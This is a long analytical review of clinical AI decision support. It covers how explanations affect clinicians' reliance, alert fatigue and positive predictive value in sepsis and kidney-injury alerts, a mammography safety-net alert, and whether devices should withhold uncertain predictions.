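The researchers also report an average gap of only 0.040 between confidence and accuracy in the dynamic group, but this result needs checking. They define accuracy as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If they measured the gap case by case, physicians would have needed nearly full confidence whenever they were right and almost none whenever they were wrong. They probably compared average confidence with average accuracy instead, which would make the result much less impressive.

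### Which explanations help which users?

Fluent text is the riskiest format for lay people because it helps them most when the model is right and harms them most when it is wrong, and they can't tell which is happening. A device that reports directly to patients would be safer with a prediction alone or with similar images, unless its accuracy is very high for the people who use it.

The evidence for physicians outside their specialty is weaker. In the skin study, no explanation clearly improved on the prediction alone, although text may have helped these physicians recognise when they were likely to be wrong. Specialists have gained a few points of accuracy from step-by-step reasoning and from explanations in their own clinical terms. Most of that gain probably came from accepting good advice, so these formats suit an accurate device that specialists tend to ignore.

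The skin study and the radiology trial seem to conflict on whether text helps physicians. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this, since an explanation is easier to judge when the reader could nearly have reached the answer alone. The radiologists had a written history as well as a scan and were right in most cases without help, so they had something to compare the reasoning with. The primary-care physicians had only a photograph and usually didn't know the diagnosis.

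Feature-level explanations, the kind sepsis tools usually show, have the least evidence of reducing over-reliance. Jacobs and colleagues tested them alongside wrong advice, and the clinicians who saw them scored lowest of any group in the experiment, though this may have been due to chance.

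## How do alerts about risk and uncertainty lead to alert fatigue?

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the emergency department and 50 of them have sepsis. The tool raises an alert for 80% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and no alert for 90% of those without it (its specificity).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
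| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A nurse who answers all 135 alerts will find sepsis 40 times, a positive predictive value of about 30%.

If the same tool is used on a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, it catches eight of them and raises 99 false alerts, so its positive predictive value is 8 out of 107, or 7.5%. The nurse gets about four-fifths as many alerts as before, but only a fifth as many true ones. To bring the positive predictive value back to 30%, the developers would have to raise the specificity from 90% to about 98% without losing any sensitivity.

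In general, if *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

When a condition is rare, nearly all patients are free of it, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones.

### Too many alerts, or too many false ones?

Clinicians may stop responding to alerts because they get more than they have time to sort through, or because they learn from experience that most are false. People often respond to a signal about as often as it proves worthwhile, a habit called probability matching. If the nurse in the emergency department responded to 30% of the alerts and couldn't tell the true ones from the false, she would reach 12 of the 40 septic patients the tool had found. The tool's sensitivity would still be 80%, but only 24% of the patients with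 sepsis would benefit.

How a designer can reduce alert fatigue depends on its cause. If the cause is the number of alerts, removing any of them should help, including true ones of little importance. If the cause is false alerts, the designer has to make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for evidence of two explanations for alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The first was overload, which included uninformative alerts because clinicians have to spend effort separating them from the useful ones. The second was desensitisation, in which clinicians pay less attention to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The data covered about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings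 about drug interactions and allergies.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts.

If extra reminders cause the 30% drop in acceptance, adding a reminder can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, which is close to the typical figures in the study. She accepts an average of 0.60 reminders per visit. With four reminders, her acceptance rate falls to 14% and she accepts 0.56. With five, she accepts 0.49.

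The study can't establish cause and effect, because it compared clinicians who differed in other ways. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit were also more likely to accept reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation well. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they take, explains this. An earlier review they cite found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed.

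The evidence that clinicians learn to ignore alerts is also indirect. The researchers had too many alerts, more than a million, to check which were false, so they used repeats as a stand-in for false alerts. Clinicians dismissed 87.9% of a reminder's repeats if they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. They may have learned to ignore the reminder, or it may have been wrong for that patient every time.

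To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, especially among clinicians who were already getting thousands of alerts a year. In another study they cite, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

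### What an override means

Hospitals usually measure alert fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without doing what the alert recommends. The meta-analysis *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports an average override rate of 90% for drug interaction warnings.

That figure alone doesn't show that clinicians are fatigued. In the emergency department example, a nurse who dismissed all 95 false alerts and no others would have an override rate of 70% without making a mistake. To detect fatigue, a hospital would need evidence that clinicians were responding less often over time to alerts that deserved a response.

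Some overrides aren't even refusals. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports on an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or 59.6%. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If the alert had been about an uncertain prediction, those would have been the right responses, yet the software would have counted them as failures. (Nobody can tell from the clicks how many clinicians did what they said they would.)

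A low level of reported fatigue can be just as misleading. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some of the hospital doctors interviewed felt less fatigue from alerts they found useless. One said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". A manufacturer that surveyed this doctor about alert fatigue would get a reassuring answer even though the alert has no effect.

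### The Epic sepsis model and its replacement

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Independent researchers, including Wong, Otles and colleagues in 2021, found it poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a clinician had already suspected an infection.

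Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows the results for the new version.

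| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the original, whose positive predictive value was between 7% and 14% at the same sensitivity. But prevalence matters as much here as in the invented example. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

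These percentages count each patient once, which makes the model look better. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient can stay above the threshold for hours. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores, only 2 to 4% of those above the threshold came within four hours before sepsis. Even with a 12-hour window, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis. In Oregon, the positive predictive value was 26% when counting patients and 2% when counting scores in the four-hour window. A hospital choosing a product will probably see the 26% figure, but if nobody silences the repeated alerts, its nurses will experience a rate closer to 2%.

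The study measured how many alerts the model would produce and how often they would be correct, both of which can affect alert fatigue. It did not measure how clinicians responded, so it provides only indirect evidence about fatigue itself.

### A true alert that didn't help

A large randomised trial of alerts for acute kidney injury found that accuracy is not enough either. This condition is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. Doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms, but software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that laboratories measure routinely. Alerts based on creatinine are nearly always correct. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients in the trial did not have the condition, and laboratory errors had made them appear to have it.

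*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of the patients, an alert appeared whenever someone authorized to order treatment opened the patient's chart. The alert let them add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of standard tests. It did not recommend anything specific to the patient, such as stopping a drug that could damage the kidneys.

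Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those without. Clinicians had noticed the alerts, since they recorded the diagnosis more often (70.0% against 63.0%) and ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests, but these changes didn't improve patients' outcomes.

The alerts may have done harm at two of the six hospitals, which were smaller, non-teaching hospitals. Among the 765 trial patients at these two hospitals, 15.6% of those with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without.

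The risk of a chance finding is higher because the researchers had planned to look at each hospital separately, and grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. But the difference was large (P = 0.003), and the death rate among patients without alerts was not unusually low, since it had also been 8.6% two years before the trial. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. Wilson and colleagues say the result should be used to generate hypotheses, which seems right, though non-teaching hospitals would be unwise to ignore it.

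The trial doesn't support alert fatigue as the explanation for the association between the alerts and death. The association didn't change when the researchers accounted for the number of other alerts, such as those for sepsis and drug interactions. Extra fluids didn't explain it either. The researchers can only guess that the alerts may have distracted clinicians from something more important, or that clinicians may have done something unnecessary because they feared being blamed for doing nothing.

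Other studies of these alerts give mixed results. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. The alerts were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury but also with more dialysis. Results seem to depend on the type of study. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) found that seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials were less favourable. Hospitals often improve in several ways at once, so simply comparing results before and after an alert is introduced may overstate its benefit.

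*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) later tested a more specific alert, for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that clinicians who got the alert stopped significantly more of these drugs, and that outcomes improved in one subgroup of the more than 5,000 patients. A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence that the alert improves outcomes. The change in prescribing is more convincing, and we would expect it if clinicians find it easier to act on "this patient is taking a drug that harms the kidneys" than on "this patient has kidney injury".

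### An alert that waits for the radiologist

PRAIM, a German study of breast cancer screening, tested a much more selective alert. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists independently read each woman's scans. They could choose to use Vara, a viewer with AI support, and at least one did so for 260,739 of the women.

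The viewer includes a feature called the safety net. The radiologist first reads the scan without knowing whether the model has classified it as highly suspicious. An alert appears only if she marks the scan as normal and the model has classified it as highly suspicious. The alert outlines the suspicious region and prompts her to reconsider.

| Step | Number | Share of 260,739 women |
|---|---|---|
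| Model rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist saw the alert | 2,233 | 0.9% |
| Radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 | 0.4% |
| Woman came back for more tests | 541 | 0.2% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 0.08% |

Radiologists therefore saw an alert for about one woman in 117 and accepted 48% of them. Yet only about 9% of the alerts they saw led to a cancer diagnosis, a much lower positive predictive value than the 30% of the imaginary sepsis tool. (The true figure could be higher, because nobody yet knows how many women had cancer among the 1,156 whose alerts the radiologists rejected.)

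Radiologists didn't ignore most of these alerts despite their low positive predictive value, probably in part because of how the alerts were designed. They were rare, and each one contradicted a decision the radiologist had just made, so it always gave her new information. Each alert also showed her which region to look at, and she could check it immediately. The median reading time for a safety-net scan was 99 seconds, about a minute longer than for a scan the model hadn't tagged. By contrast, a sepsis alert may require someone to walk to another room, examine a patient and order blood tests.

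Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Each scan's other reader might have caught some of them, but the overall results suggest that the claim is mostly right. After statistical adjustment, women whose scans were read with AI support had about one more cancer detected per 1,000 than other women, and the 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000. However, 61 of the 204 were very early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm. The study wasn't randomised, radiologists chose which scans to read with the viewer, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

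### Why uncertainty is a poor reason to interrupt

The safety net appears only when the model is confident. Vara also tagged 59.4% of the scans as normal and left the remaining 39%, about 102,000 scans, untagged because the model wasn't confident either way. If the software had interrupted radiologists for each of these, they would have seen about 46 times as many alerts. Doctors found cancer in at most 1.4% of these women, compared with 9% for the safety net.

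Uncertain cases are likely to be numerous and mostly harmless in other settings too. COMPOSER labelled 20% of prediction windows without sepsis as indeterminate, and 8% of those with it. If a device flagged patients in the emergency department as uncertain at the same rates, it would flag 194 of the 1,000, and four of them would have sepsis. That is 2%, compared with 5% of all the patients. The nurse could correctly conclude that a patient with an uncertainty alert was less likely than average to have sepsis, and she might reasonably attend to him last.

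Clinicians also have little chance to learn whether an uncertainty alert was useful. When the tool raises an alert for sepsis, blood cultures and the patient's progress eventually show whether it was right. But if the alert reads "This estimate is unreliable" and the patient turns out not to have sepsis, that outcome doesn't show whether the estimate was unreliable, and the nurse will remember only that the alert interrupted her work and the patient was fine.

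The cause of the uncertainty also often lasts. A patient who is unlike the training data when a nurse opens his chart at noon will still be unlike it when the evening shift arrives. Unless the software suppresses repeat alerts, most alerts will be repeats, which clinicians in the New York study tended to dismiss.

Finally, most uncertainty alerts don't give the clinician anything to do. The kidney alerts had this problem even though they were almost always correct. An alert such as "Interval: 25 to 55%" gives even less guidance, and the hospital manager who asked what to do with the uncertainty in a staffing forecast would probably ask the same about a patient. The exception is uncertainty with a cause that someone can fix, such as a missing lactate result or a sensor that has fallen off. An alert about a missing result can recommend a test, and it no longer applies once the result arrives.

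Manufacturers may still choose to interrupt for every doubtful prediction, to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Fewer alerts, or different people to answer them

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold for an alert. Suppose this lowers the sepsis tool's sensitivity from 80% to 60% and raises its specificity from 90% to 96%. Among the 1,000 patients, the tool now gives 30 true alerts and 38 false ones. The total falls from 135 to 68 and the positive predictive value rises from 30% to 44%, but the tool misses ten more patients with sepsis.

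If the nurse responds to every alert, the higher threshold is worse for those ten patients. But if she responds to alerts about as often as they are true, she will reach 13 patients with sepsis at the higher threshold and 12 at the lower one. This model of a nurse's behavior is crude, but it shows why a hospital choosing a threshold needs to know how often its staff respond to alerts as well as how accurate the tool is.

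Hospitals can't simply copy each other's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new Epic model, Michigan needed an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory needed one at 37. With Michigan's threshold, Emory would have caught more cases but had many more false alerts.

Another remedy is to sort alerts into tiers so that only the most important ones interrupt the clinician. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital whose software checked prescriptions at three levels.

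| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The alert levels covered different kinds of mistake, so we can't tell from these figures what would happen if the hospital promoted a reminder to a warning. The high rate for mandatory alerts may also reflect how hard they are to bypass more than whether doctors agreed with them. But reminders made up 42% of all alerts and only about 1% of interceptions, so the hospital could probably have removed most of them and lost few interceptions. A passive flag about uncertainty would look like a reminder to most clinicians, so it might also have little effect.

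Suppressing repeats is a more attractive option, because the clinician has already seen the information. In the New York study, about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and a third of her drug warnings were repeats for the same patient within a year. Wong and colleagues estimated that silencing the Epic model for eight hours after each alert would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but most of those left would still be false. A patient can get much worse in eight hours, so a careful design would still send an alert if the score rose sharply.

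Alerts can repeat even when software suppresses them. In the kidney trial, once a clinician had agreed or disagreed with an alert, the software hid it from her for 48 hours, but every other clinician who opened the chart still got it. The alerts for a typical patient reached seven people. Some repeated alerts are false for a reason already in the patient's record. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) proposes using evidence that a patient has tolerated a drug to identify mistaken allergy warnings. Otherwise, these warnings can get clinicians into the habit of overriding alerts.

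Hospitals can also send the alert to someone else, which helps when the original recipient can't act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that asked staff to verify the medicines a newly admitted patient takes at home. It sometimes appeared when an outpatient clinician who wasn't involved in the admission opened the record. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment after they had already completed one, and offered them no action to take.

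If an alert is merely unreliable, it is less clear that a different recipient will respond better. Nurse practitioners in the New York study accepted more drug warnings than physicians did, but the rates were only 0.9% and 0.2%. Wong and colleagues suggest having bedside nurses screen the patients whom the sepsis model flags, so that physicians hear only about the likelier cases. This would spare physicians false alerts but send them to nurses, who may already get too many. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work. In some hospitals, staff avoided the alarms or turned them off.

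## Should a device withhold predictions it is unsure of?

Withholding uncertain predictions may reduce both alert fatigue and over-reliance, because a withheld prediction adds no alert for a nurse to answer and nobody can over-rely on a prediction they never see. But clinicians must then make decisions about those patients without the device's help. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well they make those decisions and how they interpret the lack of a prediction.

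### What an answer costs

Kompa and colleagues describe the usual rule for abstaining as a scoring system. A right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and abstaining carries a penalty *a* between 0 and 1. If the device answers, its expected penalty is the probability that it is wrong, so it should abstain whenever that probability is greater than *a*.

Suppose *a* is 0.2, so that five abstentions are as bad as one mistake, and the sepsis tool can answer "sepsis" or "no sepsis" or abstain. For a patient with a predicted sepsis probability of 75%, the better answer is "sepsis", but it has a 25% chance of being wrong, so the tool withholds it. For a patient at 85%, the chance of error is 15%, so the tool answers. It withholds its answer for every patient between 20% and 80%, including the man at 40%. If *a* were 0.5 or more, the tool would never abstain, because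 the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

Missing sepsis is usually worse than a false alarm. Let a missed case cost *M* and a false alarm cost *F*. For a patient with risk *p*, answering "no sepsis" has an expected cost of *pM*, and answering "sepsis" has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Abstaining is cheapest when *a* is smaller than both, which happens when

*a*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *a*/*F*.

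If a missed case has a weight of 10 and a false alarm has a weight of 1, the tool should abstain when the predicted risk of sepsis is between 2% and 80%. A patient with a predicted risk of 10%, who would have been labelled "no sepsis" under the first rule, now gets no answer. In an emergency department where 5% of patients have sepsis, the tool would give no answer for a patient of average risk.

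That band is probably too wide, because a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining is too low. When the tool abstains, the physician has to decide, and she misses sepsis too. The penalty should include her time and her expected mistakes, which count for more when the penalty for a missed case is higher. If *a* rises to 0.5, the band shrinks to between 5% and 50%.

The rule also assumes that the device gives a verdict rather than a risk. If the device displays a risk of 40%, a physician who treats anyone above 30% can act on it, and hiding the figure would deprive her of useful information. A better reason to withhold a risk is that it is unreliable, for example because the patient is unlike those in the training data. The rule can't detect this because it relies on the model's probabilities being correct.

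### Fewer answers, fewer errors

In selective prediction, a device withholds predictions it is unsure of. Developers judge the rule for withholding them by plotting the error rate among patients who receive a prediction against the share of patients who receive one. In an invented example, a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and ranks them by confidence.

| Patients answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
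|---|---|---|
| The 500 most confident | 10 | 2.0% |
| The 700 most confident | 20 | 2.9% |
| The 900 most confident | 50 | 5.6% |
| All 1,000 | 90 | 9.0% |

The last 100 patients account for 40 of the 90 errors. With *a* at 0.2, withholding those 100 predictions gives a total penalty of 50 + 100 × 0.2 = 70, compared with 90 for withholding none. Withholding the next 200 as well raises the penalty to 80, because it avoids only 30 errors but adds 200 × 0.2 = 40.

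A hospital that doesn't want to set a penalty for abstention can instead choose a maximum error rate and let the device give answers for as many patients as that limit allows. Kompa and colleagues note that either kind of rule can be converted into the other. Limiting the error rate can also provide a guarantee about the answers a clinician sees, which prediction sets do not. If a developer fixed the cut-off in advance and found 20 errors among 700 patients who received an answer, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 4%. The claim would hold only for patients like those tested.

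Withholding uncertain predictions lowers the error rate only if the device is less confident when it is wrong. GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to its errors in the Wuhan experiment, so withholding its less confident answers would have lowered its error rate by only about one percentage point. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested a range of models that identify patients' conditions from intensive-care data. The models performed well by standard measures, but withholding their uncertain predictions could make their performance substantially worse, because they were often uncertain when right and confident when wrong.

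Even a good curve describes only the patients for whom the device gave a prediction. To estimate how the device and clinicians would perform together, researchers usually fill in the withheld cases with clinicians' past decisions, made without AI. This assumes that clinicians who know the device has withheld a prediction will decide as they would have without the device.

### An experiment with 259 clinicians

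*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood or remove enough carbon dioxide from it. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none. The clinicians rated how likely each condition was and chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three.

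Each clinician assessed three cases alone and then six with a model that scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see all the scores or to see some replaced by a message that the model "defers to you". They used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden predictions. No real device could identify its own mistakes this well, so the experiment shows close to the most that hiding predictions could help.

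The table covers only the conditions for which the software judged the prediction harmful.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Condition diagnosed when absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
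| Condition missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points, and hiding those predictions recovered 5 points. Diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely. The researchers emphasise treatment because it affects patients, but they had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and hiding did better on that measure than their summary suggests. They compared each group with the clinicians' own performance without AI but didn't compare the groups with each other, so they don't report whether the 5-point recovery could be due to chance.

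Hiding the predictions returned needless treatment to its rate without AI, but clinicians missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which was not significant. Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that undertreating these patients may do more harm than overtreating them, so a hospital might prefer slightly lower overall accuracy if clinicians missed fewer needed treatments.

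### Silence as a "no"

When the model was wrong about a patient who had a condition, the hidden score rated the condition unlikely. Clinicians who saw such scores missed 41% of the needed treatments, and those who saw "the model defers to you" missed 42%. The message therefore had about the same effect as a wrong "unlikely" score. The fall in mistaken diagnoses, from 28% without AI to 21% when scores were hidden, is consistent with this but may be due to chance.

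This happened even though the clinicians had been told what the message meant. To continue, they had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But most warning systems give no alert when they find nothing, and a clinician who has used them for years may still take silence to mean a negative result after reading one sentence to the contrary. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen come to mind more easily. If the model rates pneumonia as likely and defers on heart failure, the physician already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for another.

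In exploratory comparisons, withholding uncertain predictions raised missed treatments by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. This might mean that clinicians learn with experience to interpret a missing prediction correctly. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

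The order of the cases is another possible explanation. Everyone did the cases without AI first, and no group continued without AI to the end. Missed treatments rose in both groups, as would happen if clinicians became tired or less inclined to treat as they went on. They didn't rise for conditions the model got right, which counts against this explanation, but correct predictions could have hidden the effect.

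The result may also not apply to a sepsis tool, which gives or withholds a single prediction. Jabbour and colleagues describe an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none, and deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. A blank beside two visible scores is probably easier to misread than a screen with no score. A designer could reduce the risk in either case by replacing the blank with an instruction, such as "Not assessed: check for heart failure yourself", but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this.

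### Handing over the hardest cases

Patients who are difficult for the model are often difficult for clinicians too. Without AI, the clinicians in this experiment made the right treatment decision 76% of the time for conditions the model got right, but only 62% of the time for conditions where the software would have withheld its prediction. They also rated cases as slightly harder when the model withheld a prediction. A device that withholds predictions on the hardest cases therefore leaves those cases to clinicians who may be wrong more than a third of the time.

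The rule for abstaining should compare the model's chance of error with the clinician's for the same kind of patient, and the model's confidence measures only the first. If the model has a 30% chance of error and clinicians would be wrong 38% of the time, abstaining makes the decision worse, even though the model is unsure. If clinicians would be wrong only 5% of the time, the model should abstain even when it is 90% sure.

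CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learns this comparison from past cases. For each case, it needs the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. It finds the ranges of scores in which clinicians were right more often than the AI, and defers to them in those ranges. It doesn't need the scan, so a hospital could add it to a product without access to the product's inner workings. On archived British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with an arbitrator, at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

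These are strong results, but the clinicians in the archive had read the scans without an AI deferring to them. The estimate depends on the assumption that the respiratory-failure experiment put in doubt, and on clinicians continuing to perform as they did in the archive. Radiologists who read only the scans that an AI deferred would see a different mix of cases, and might suspect cancer more readily or tire sooner.

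Counting cases can also exaggerate how much work a device saves. Suppose 900 easy scans take two minutes each and 100 hard ones take ten. If the device handles all of the easy scans, clinicians have 90% fewer to read, but their reading time falls only from 2,800 minutes to 1,000, or by 64%. A manager who cut staff by 90% would leave the remaining radiologists with about 3.6 times as much work as they could do.

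According to Jabbour and colleagues, researchers have mostly evaluated selective prediction by simulation. The limits of that approach are clearest in a simulation that also measures which patients benefit.

### Hiding predictions and fairness

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (*Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2026), Brown, Wrenn and colleagues used emergency department records from two hospitals, Vanderbilt in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. One model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care within a day. Another predicted at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. A second layer of software, the auditor, hid predictions it classified as likely to be wrong or highly uncertain.

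The clinicians were simulated. Their original decisions came from the records, and rules determined when they would change those decisions. They always accepted a prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had five or more chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted one in five of the other predictions. They changed a decision only if the model rated the patient as sicker than they had.

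The table shows the AUC. The last column gives the range over three ways of choosing what to hide.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Every prediction shown | Some hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.89–0.92 |

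Hiding predictions undid most or all of the damage from following the model at discharge, where clinicians were better than the model, but it also gave up most of the benefit at triage, where the model was better. In Boston, clinicians did best at discharge with no model.

To measure fairness, Brown and colleagues compared white patients with all others, patients under 50 with older ones, and men with all others. For each pair, they averaged the gaps in the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so a lower score meant fairer decisions. For example, if decisions caught 80% of seriously ill white patients and 70% of other seriously ill patients, and the false positive rates for the two groups were 10% and 14%, the score would be (10 + 4) / 2, or 7 points.

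With the realistic models, decisions were usually fairer when the software hid some predictions than when it showed them all. Hiding predictions based on their uncertainty was the fairest of the three methods in four of eight experiments, and significantly so in two. (Half of the eight used an artificial model that was right 95% of the time.) But when clinicians were more accurate than the model, hiding predictions didn't make decisions fairer than the clinicians' own.

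This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that hiding predictions need not widen the gaps between groups. But the simulated clinicians treated a hidden prediction as if the model didn't exist. If real clinicians took a missing prediction to mean "nothing found", they would undertreat the patients whose predictions were hidden most often. The fairness score wouldn't identify those patients, because it measures errors in the final decisions, not whose predictions the software hid. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider how clinicians would interpret a missing prediction.

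Withholding uncertain predictions can also fail a small group of patients while improving average performance. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients belong to a group that the training data barely covered.

| | Error rate if the device answers everyone | Patients answered | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 well-represented patients | 10% | 800 | 5% |
| 100 under-represented patients | 40% | 50 | 50% |
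| All patients | 13% | 850 | 7.6% |

Abstention nearly halves the overall error rate, as the bottom row shows, but half of the under-represented patients get no prediction. Predictions for the rest of that group are wrong more often than before, because the model is most confident about these patients when it is wrong. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab have shown on real data that abstention can reduce accuracy for some groups or barely improve it. Lopez and colleagues found similar misplaced confidence, particularly for under-represented conditions, and warn that the usual overall measures can hide it. Developers should therefore report the error rate and the share of patients who receive a prediction separately for each group.

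### COMPOSER at the bedside

COMPOSER, the sepsis system in San Diego, combines abstention with an explanation and an alert. It abstains based on how closely a patient resembles stored examples, not on the probability of error. It stores one collection of examples from patients with sepsis and another from patients without it. If a patient resembles neither collection closely enough, COMPOSER labels the patient indeterminate and gives no score. This check is related to the conformal method for building prediction sets.

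The device therefore gives a score to a familiar patient at 50% but may withhold one from an unfamiliar patient at 3%. This is sensible for sepsis, since a patient with few test results can get a low score just because nobody has measured anything alarming. Shashikumar and colleagues point out that such a score could create a false sense of security.

The software scored between 75% and 86% of prediction windows, depending on the hospital and unit. In emergency departments, it marked 14% to 16% of windows without sepsis and 7% to 10% of windows with sepsis as indeterminate. A patient has many windows, so one indeterminate result does not necessarily mean a missed case. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant window marked indeterminate.

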